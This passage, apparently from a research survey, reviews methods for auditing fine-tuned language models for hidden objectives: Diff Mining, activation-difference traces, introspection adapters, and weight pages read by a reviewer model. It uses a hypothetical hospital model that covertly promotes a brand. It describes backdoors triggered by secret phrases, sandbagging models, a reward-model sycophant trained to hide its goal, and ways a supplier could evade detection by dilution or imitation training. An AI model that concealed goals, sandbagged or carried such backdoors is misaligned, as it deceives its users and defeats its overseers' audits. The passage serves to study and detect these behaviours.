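Kocher and colleagues tested this on a model trained on two sets of false facts, one about baking cakes and one about comments in Python code. They asked for five topics. One consisted of words about cakes, cooking and professional technique in English and Chinese. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", although "Cake" ranked ninth. It also contained fragments such as "guard", which came from invented company names like CodeGuard in the training documents. A third topic was almost entirely pieces of words in capital letters, which came from the headings in those documents, and "Cake" ranked tenth in it.

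So the method separated the two subjects fairly well without knowing either in advance. But cakes and code comments are different topics, and the model was trained on both with the same objective, which was to predict documents that contain false facts. The capital letters came from the data's format, and nobody intended to teach them. In the hospital's model, the method might sort medical words and polite words into separate topics. It could group the brand's name with the medical words if its score rises in the same contexts as theirs. Because the method discards negative changes, it would miss a supplier's attempt to make a competitor's drug less likely to appear.

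Kocher and colleagues used simple counting on the reward-model sycophant. Forms of "AI" took the top four places in the resulting list of words, "Kotlin" (a programming language) was fifth and "chocolate" eighth, followed by the names of several chemical elements. The list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, although the last stage of training had taught the model to hide them. Other texts brought out other biases. Spanish and multilingual pages produced colour words, which match a supposed preference for colours in Spanish answers.

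The list gives an auditor good places to start, but it doesn't describe the biases. An auditor can't tell from "Kotlin" that the model believes reward models dislike a certain feature of Kotlin code. Matching words to biases is also easier when the biases are already known, and general words such as "math" and "Tech" count as matches. Counting doesn't separate the biases from one another either, because every token goes into the same list.

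Diff Mining splits outputs rather than weights. If it found a clean topic of one company's products, the hospital's auditor would know what to ask the model about but would have no vector to subtract from the weights.

### What happens when other data dilutes the training

Traces in unrelated text may be specific to narrow training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied such traces in 33 planted models. They ran 10,000 web texts through each model and its base, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated each average into words, and also added it to the model's activations while it wrote. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice talked about tripling your risk when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

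An investigating agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models after five exchanges with them. An agent that could only chat identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The details were harder to recover, and the agent with the information earned one of the two highest grades for only 30% of the models.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions a little by always predicting text about cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned models' activations along the average difference with the base model's values. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text. The average difference is also a single vector at each position, so it would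 probably mix several objectives together.

If overfitting causes the trace, adding unrelated data should weaken it, and it did. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 training documents and added ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten documents reduced the trace considerably, and at equal amounts no agent's average grade rose above 2 out of 5. Some of the reduction occurred because the models learned less. In the smallest Llama model, the trace fell to the base model's level straight away, but the model's belief in the false facts also weakened. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace.

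Diff Mining did better than the other method at every ratio Kocher and colleagues tested, from no web text to twice as much web text as training documents. It found more relevant tokens, and an agent given those tokens scored higher. This is probably because Diff Mining examines small score changes for individual tokens in each context, while the other method relies on one strong average signal. These tests diluted a single subject with neutral text, so they measured detection. A different experiment, with the cake and code model, tested separation.

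Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that dilution had a less consistent effect. They adjusted the training so that diluted and undiluted models showed the planted behaviour about equally often. They then tried to identify the behaviour using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour harder to identify in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

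This doesn't fully contradict Minder and colleagues, who used other tools and didn't hold the strength of the behaviour constant. When Szablewski and colleagues translated activation differences directly into words, dilution did tend to weaken the result, though many of the scores were too close to noise to count. Given these results, an auditor can't assume that a supplier has hidden brand answers by mixing them into general medical data.

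### How far planted models resemble ordinary training

Researchers make most planted models by adding the behaviour to a finished chat model in a short extra stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues compared this with more realistic methods. They built 61 small models using seven training recipes and three harmless behaviours, such as favouring Italian food. In one recipe, they repeated part of OLMo's original preference training with some examples changed, so that the model learned the behaviour as part of its normal training. They also trained another 96 models to imitate the answers of a planted model built on a different base.

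The table gives the average share of attempts in which the oracle method identified the behaviour:

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven recipes | 41.1% |
| Changed examples within the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitation of a planted model | 16.3% |
| Imitation of a planted model that had learned from preference pairs | 5.6% |

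The models in each comparison expressed their behaviours at similar rates, so the differences come mostly from how the models learned those behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style, which makes the behaviour easy to find. A model trained to imitate the ordinary answers of a model with a planted behaviour doesn't pick up that style. A supplier could use this method on the hospital's model by training it on medical answers from another model that already prefers the brand.

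Planted models can also be unrealistic because they are damaged. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe two models with the same false beliefs about cakes. Both showed the beliefs in about 71% of tests, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. The paper proposes checking whether every planted model shows the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and has reasoning and activations like those of the base model.

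Wang and colleagues built medical models with biases that a real one might learn, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. Training on preference pairs preserved more medical knowledge than training on the biased answers alone. They advise against mixing in general chat data unless there is another reason to, because it made the models' reasoning less like the base model's in all six comparisons. Minder and colleagues instead recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. In the medical models, however, the activation traces that mixing is supposed to remove were almost absent even without mixing.

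Their other recommendation is to move the finished model part of the way back towards its base:

θ(new) = θ₀ + qΔ

In one model with an age bias, q = 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before and restored some of the lost medical accuracy. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to meet their standard. Scaling Δ by q can make a model behave more naturally, but it barely affects how hard Δ is to split, because multiplying a matrix by q leaves its singular vectors and stable rank unchanged.

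More realistic models were sometimes easier to audit. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that translating activations into words exposed a model's behaviour more clearly when the model had kept more of its general knowledge. In their own medical models, this method exposed a racial bias more clearly when the model had kept more medical accuracy, but a gender bias less clearly when the model had kept more of its ability to chat. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that realism itself caused the differences.

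Each medical model had only one planted bias, so these audits tested detection. The *AuditBench* models combine two objectives, but in separate adapters. A supplier who trained the hospital's model on medicine, politeness and the brand at the same time would produce one adapter that was never a sum of separate ones. To test a blind split on such a model, researchers would have to train one model on all the objectives together, train a separate model on each objective from the same base, and check whether the parts recovered from the joint model resemble the separate models' task vectors.

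## Models and reviewers that put hidden objectives into words

To decide whether to use the hospital's model, an auditor may need only a correct list of its training objectives, such as medical answers, politeness and this company's products. Some researchers therefore train a fine-tuned model to describe what its fine-tuning taught it, instead of splitting the weight changes algebraically. Others convert the weight difference into a page of text and ask a second language model to read it.

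### Training models to describe their own weight changes

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as question answering. A method is given a base model, a fine-tuned version and a question about the difference between them, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and has to give the right answer in words. Nobody knows the full answer for an ordinary fine-tune, but it is easy to choose an answer first and train a model to fit it. The team did this thousands of times to produce labelled examples.

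They then trained a single LoRA adapter, φ, across all these models. For a fine-tuned model with weight difference Δᵢ, question qᵢ and correct answer yᵢ, training minimises

L(φ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | qᵢ; θ₀ + Δᵢ + φ)

where n is the number of examples and p is the probability that a model with the weights θ₀ + Δᵢ + φ gives to the answer. Only φ changes during training. Afterwards, an auditor can add φ to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask it the question.

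The method still relies on adding updates, because φ has to make the model describe Δᵢ without changing what Δᵢ does. Goel and colleagues warn that φ could interfere with Δᵢ, and point out that the combined model has no access to the original model for comparison.

In their first test, each model brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. The team trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on 100 others with new topics. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well the answer matched the true topic, Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Guessing the topic from the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. In the second test, each model was trained on 100 news stories about one event. A separate adapter recovered the event's headline, which never appeared in the stories, with an average score of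 4.22.

Each adapter did barely better than no adapter on the other's models. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret phrase instead of the topic, but it failed on all 100 test cases in each of five models. They suggest that a model can recognise a hidden behaviour by starting to produce it, whereas recovering the phrase would require running the phrase detector backwards.

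Each of these models had only one change to report. The fine-tunes people use in practice often change many behaviours at once, and Goel and colleagues leave those to future research.

### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same loss with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a much wider range of behaviours. They built 682 models in eight categories. Some mention tidal pools in any context, some play down fire risks, and some always recommend the cheapest home. The questions were general, such as whether the model behaves unusually only on certain prompts, and the correct answer was a first-person description.

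Larger models learned this better. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions for new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

A model trained to report its behaviours may also report ones it doesn't have. To discourage this, the team kept a tenth of the behaviours out of the first stage of training, then asked the models with those behaviours to describe themselves. A judge model scored each description from 1 to 10. The team paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with ones that scored at least 2 points lower, and true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. A second stage of training on these pairs made the better description more likely relative to the worse one.

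This refinement improved accuracy, and Shenoy and colleagues think it did so by suppressing invented reports. They also say it may have helped simply because it replaced imitation training that was no longer useful, since an adapter trained on only 40% of the models did just as well on *AuditBench*.

On *AuditBench*, an investigating agent using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines a model's internals. That comparison doesn't include SVD truncation. Its success rates seem to average about 60% across the benchmark's four kinds of model, though with a different investigator.

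The agent had ten guesses for each model and needed only one to be right. A successful audit could therefore produce one correct description and nine wrong ones, and the auditor would have to find the correct one. The score also doesn't measure whether the agent identified the models' other objective, concealment.

Shenoy and colleagues also scored the adapter's descriptions directly, and at least one was correct for 50 of the 56 models. The standard for correctness was loose. In one example from the judge's instructions, a model withholds information from users who might harm animals. A report that it brings up animal welfare on every possible subject counts as correct, though only the topic is right. By this standard, a self-report that the hospital's model often talks about a certain company could also count as correct.

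### Several behaviours in one model

One of the eight training categories resembles the hospital's case most closely. It contains 56 models with one harmful behaviour each, such as encouraging users to become emotionally dependent. Three quarters of them also learned one or two harmless habits as distractors, such as starting every statement with an invented time of day and imaginary weather. Each model learned everything from a single mixed dataset, so its weight difference comes from joint training and isn't a sum of separate adapters. In one group, the distractors made up half the data and the harmful behaviour a quarter.

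The refinement stage helped particularly with this category. But the adapter only had to report the harmful behaviour, which is easier than listing everything the model had learned. Shenoy and colleagues also trained the adapter for the main *AuditBench* test without this category, so that adapter was not trained on mixtures of this kind.

A model with several unusual habits may report some and leave out others. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models from an earlier exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both deliberately do badly on certain tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and one also has distractor habits. For these models, they used an adapter trained on seven categories, including sandbagging and the mixtures with distractors. The model with distractors often reported them alongside the sandbagging or instead of it, especially when asked about quirks in general. Similarly,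 if the auditor asked the hospital's model about unusual habits, it might describe its politeness and leave out the brand.

The two models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for *AuditBench* models that don't sandbag. Even when the general claim was right, the details were usually wrong. The models typically said that they would answer certain questions incorrectly unless the user supplied a password, which was true of the adapter's training examples but not of these two models. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless model to use as a control, and they caution that the two models may share some unrelated feature with the training examples.

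### False reports and misplaced ones

Invented reports were still common after the refinement. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to the original Llama model, many of the reported behaviours came from the adapter's training examples rather than the model. An auditor who reads "I recommend one company's products" therefore needs to know how often the adapter would produce the same report on a clean medical model, which they could estimate by applying it to several.

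The choice of training examples also affects what the adapter reports. When the team included a category of benign personas, such as a safety-minded medical expert, the average rate of correct reports of misaligned behaviour in *AuditBench* models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples biased the adapter towards harmless answers.

Even a true report may not describe the weight difference. In another experiment, the team used two *AuditBench* models with hidden behaviours as base models and trained a new adapter on fine-tunes of each, but never trained it to report the behaviour already in the base. With the adapter, the base models still reported their own hidden behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when later fine-tuning introduced the behaviours. Without an adapter, the models never reported the behaviours when asked directly.

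This is useful to an auditor who wants to know everything about a model, but it makes the reports unreliable as an account of Δ. If the hospital's base model already favoured the company's products, the auditor could wrongly blame the supplier. The auditor could reasonably check for this by applying the same adapter to the base model, but a behaviour that appears in only 8% of answers is easy to miss.

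### Side effects that nobody chose

In the studies above, researchers chose a behaviour, trained it into a model and then asked the model to report it. A real fine-tune can also change behaviour that its developer never considered. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained models to report such changes, using 213 published adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B.

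To make the labels, the team ran 1,523 prompts from safety tests, in 13 categories such as cyberattacks and fraud, through each fine-tune and its base model. A judge scored from 1 to 5 how far each answer complied with the harmful request. The label that the model had to give as its answer described how a category's average score changed from the base model to the fine-tune, for example that the fine-tune had become slightly riskier on cyberattacks.

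The team also redesigned the adapter so that it could examine the fine-tuning separately. In an ordinary introspection adapter, each layer with input x produces

W₀x + ΔWx + BAx

where ΔW is the fine-tuning update and BA the introspection adapter, which receives only x. The new design replaces the last two terms:

W₀x + B[A₁n(W₀x); A₂n(ΔWx)]

Here n rescales a vector to a standard size, and the semicolon means stacking the two results into one vector. The adapter now receives the contributions of the base model and the fine-tune as separate inputs. On Qwen, feeding it their sum instead lowered macro-F1 on the hardest test from 32.5 to 17.5. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to each of the five possible answers, which range from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier".

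When both the fine-tunes and the categories were absent from training, the new adapter averaged 41.3 over accuracy and macro-F1, compared with 35.3 for the ordinary adapter, 36.8 for a simple classifier that read the model's activations, and 33.7 for always giving the most common training answer. When only the categories were new, the classifier scored higher than the new adapter, 54.1 to 52.3. The improvement was also uneven. On Gemma, with both models and categories new, the adapter got the direction of the change right 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the constant answer. Unlike the classifier, an adapter can write a report, and the new adapter's reports were better than the ordinary adapter's in every setting.

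This method describes changes in behaviour, whatever objective caused them. That would help the hospital if medical training had made its model more willing to explain how to obtain illegal drugs. But each question names the category to report on, so the auditor has to think of it first.

### Reading a weight difference against a brief

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, considers a team that receives a fine-tuned model from a supplier. The team also has the base model and a brief, a few sentences on what the fine-tuning was meant to change. A script turns the difference between the two models' weights into one page of text without running either model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reads the page, the brief and six example tasks, and decides whether the fine-tuning did anything relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover.

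The script uses the matrix E, which has one row per token and converts the model's final internal state into a score for every next token. For any direction u in that state, the product Eu shows which tokens lie along u. For the first table on the page, the script takes the top 16 singular vectors of the change in each matrix that writes to the internal state, and the individual neurons that changed most. It lists the 40 tokens that stand out most, giving less weight to tokens that also stand out in clean fine-tunes.

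In three models that Bulut used to develop the method, the top 16 singular vectors held only 15–19% of the squared change in one of the main matrices of the median layer. But in most matrices of the *AuditBench* adapters, a single direction held at least half. Keeping only a few directions of the weight change in Bulut's models would therefore discard most of it, though the size of the discarded part doesn't show how much of the behaviour would be lost.

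The second table therefore uses the whole change in one component, the feed-forward part of the last layer. For each token t in the example answers, with input vector e(t), the script calculates

d(t) = F₁(e(t)) − F₀(e(t))

where F₀ and F₁ are that component before and after fine-tuning. It then lists the five tokens with the highest scores in E·d(t). A row of the table shows which tokens the fine-tuning promotes where the model is about to write t.

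Bulut first trained Gemma 3 270M, a very small general-purpose model, to write code, and then tested the method on fine-tunes of that model. The main hidden rule made the generated code contact a different web address whenever a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. The example tasks used addresses ending in "test", while the rule produced addresses ending in "invalid". One row on a typical page showed that the fine-tuning promoted "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". This happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes.

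The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 full fine-tunes with this rule and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. Its verdicts depended on the rows that showed the rule. When Bulut deleted those rows, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, but it flagged 41 when he deleted the same number of other rows.

The steps before the language model's review may explain most of its success. A simple script that searched the same page for an unexpected word in a web address also flagged 40 of the 47, although it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Over a wider set of comparisons, the reviewer's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on models that should and shouldn't be flagged) was 92.8% and the script's was 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

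Running the models revealed more than reading the weights. Bulut had the base model and the fine-tune each read the six example tasks with their answers, and listed the tokens that the fine-tune made at least twice as likely. The secret phrase appeared nowhere in this text. The same reviewer then read these lists in place of the weight pages:

| Models with the hidden rule | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the output comparison |
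|---|---|---|
| 47 full fine-tunes | 40 | 46 |
| 48 LoRA adapters | 0 | 41 |

The adapters changed only the attention layers, so the second table on their weight pages was empty. Their result of zero applies only to this page format and doesn't show that adapters can't be read from their weights.

The page also worked best for the kind of rule that Bulut designed it to show. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to another new address, 6 of 15 that sent an extra request, and none of the 12 that changed a single character. It flagged 2 of 16 models with harmful rules that a different language model had proposed.

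### What the brief changes

Without a brief, the hospital's auditor has to name every objective, and each omission is an error. With a brief that says "accurate medical answers in a polite tone", the auditor only has to find something the brief doesn't cover. The auditor doesn't have to separate the declared objectives, for example by deciding whether answering in full sentences belongs to medicine or to politeness, because the brief covers both. One clear sign of the brand is enough to show that the model has an objective outside the brief.

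The brief is also the standard for judging what the auditor finds. A new web address may be legitimate, for example if a company asked its supplier to move its code to a new domain. The reviewer flagged only 1 of the same 47 models when the brief allowed the exact redirect in question, but 42 when it allowed a redirect to a different address. The reviewer flagged none of 16 models with harmless hidden rules, such as renaming a variable.

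In an earlier trial by Bulut, a language model examined the weights with its own analysis code and flagged only 2 of the 17 models that had a hidden rule. It often found the changed output but didn't call it a backdoor unless it also found the secret phrase. The later study gave the reviewer a brief and asked about undeclared changes, so the reviewer didn't need the phrase. That study also introduced the page of tokens, so the improvement can't be credited to the brief alone.

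Bulut's briefs gave the reviewer considerable help. The standard brief said that the fine-tuning should not change where requests go, and the instructions listed a request's destination among the things that matter for security. The hospital's equivalent would be a sentence saying that the training must not change which products the model recommends, and somebody would have to think of that in advance.

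The method also assumes that the brief is correct. If the supplier wrote the brief and declared in it that the model follows a guideline listing the company's painkiller first, a reviewer would treat the brand's appearance on the page as authorised. A vague brief, such as "adapt the model to our hospital", would authorise almost anything.

### Testing one suspicion

An auditor who already suspects a behaviour can test for it without asking the model to describe it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model on obvious examples of the behaviour while letting only a small share of the adjustable weights change, usually between 3% and 25%. They divide the resulting score by the score the model reaches when all those weights can change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should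 learn to show it openly with less training.

The open model Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but only on prompts that are hard to find. With 5% of the adjustable weights free to change, its ratio for this behaviour was 0.64. The ratio was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in the model.

The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from their base model, using training examples that were merely related to the hidden behaviour. For a model that is sceptical of certain AI laws, the examples were arguments for releasing powerful AI systems quickly. The test is easier to use when the examples don't have to match the behaviour exactly, but a positive result then indicates a general area rather than an exact objective. Kane and colleagues selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, and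 they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

The hospital's auditor could train one copy of the model to promote the suspected company and another to promote a competitor. If the first copy learned much faster than the second, and the base model showed no such gap, the suspicion would be stronger. The auditor could also check the suspicion with an introspection adapter. When Shenoy and colleagues trained one on yes-or-no questions as well, it was right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had a given behaviour.

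### The sycophant's biases and its goal

Three of the methods have been tried on the reward-model sycophant, which has 52 biases to find and one goal behind them, pleasing reward models. Their scores count different things:

| Method | What counts as finding a bias | Biases found | What came out about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD truncation, one part kept | One of ten guesses names it | 0 | Nothing |
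| SVD truncation, three parts kept | One of ten guesses names it | 3 | The investigator brought up reward models |
| Diff Mining | A token on the list is related to it | At least a third | General "AI" tokens |
| Introspection adapter | The model admits it in one of 100 answers | 16 | Nothing |

The adapter's 16 is almost the same as Diff Mining's third, but the adapter's result is more informative because an admission describes what the model does, while a token such as "chocolate" shows only where to look. SVD truncation could score no higher than ten, so its three correct guesses don't show that it recovers less. Without the adapter, the sycophant admitted two biases when asked the same questions.

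Sixteen is a good result for an adapter that had learned to report one behaviour per model. One of the 16 was a bias that the sycophant had read about but never practised in its behavioural training. But it never said in any of the answers that it was trying to score well with reward models.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that before the concealment stage, the sycophantic model's answers attributed its odd habits to what reward models prefer. After that stage, such explanations almost disappeared. The concealment training had specifically targeted them, which may be why the adapter brought out individual biases but not the goal. Another possible reason is that the adapter's training answers mostly described single behaviours, though some included a purpose, such as playing down fire risks to cause harm. Applying the adapter to the sycophantic model from before the concealment stage would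 help to decide between these explanations.

Truncation came closest to putting the hidden objective into words. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* reports that the truncated model's own answers mentioned reward models once when two parts of each matrix were kept and three times when three were kept. Diff Mining ranked "AI" first in its list of tokens, which Kocher and colleagues interpret as the theme that connects the biases. But "AI" only names a topic, and a model trained to write news about AI could produce the same tokens.

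Mentioning reward models doesn't prove that a model has the goal either. The sycophant first learned about the biases from documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues could already get it to confess after that stage, before any training had rewarded it for exploiting the biases. A model that confesses could therefore be repeating the documents without showing what it later learned to pursue.

Better evidence is behaviour that the goal predicts but a list of trained habits doesn't. Sheshadri and colleagues rewarded a model for exploiting some of reward models' biases, and this training also made it exploit five biases they had left out. An auditor who suspects such a goal could tell the model about an invented preference of reward models and check whether its answers change to match. In the hospital's case, the auditor could describe a new product from the same company, one that can't have appeared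 in the training data, and see whether the model starts recommending it.
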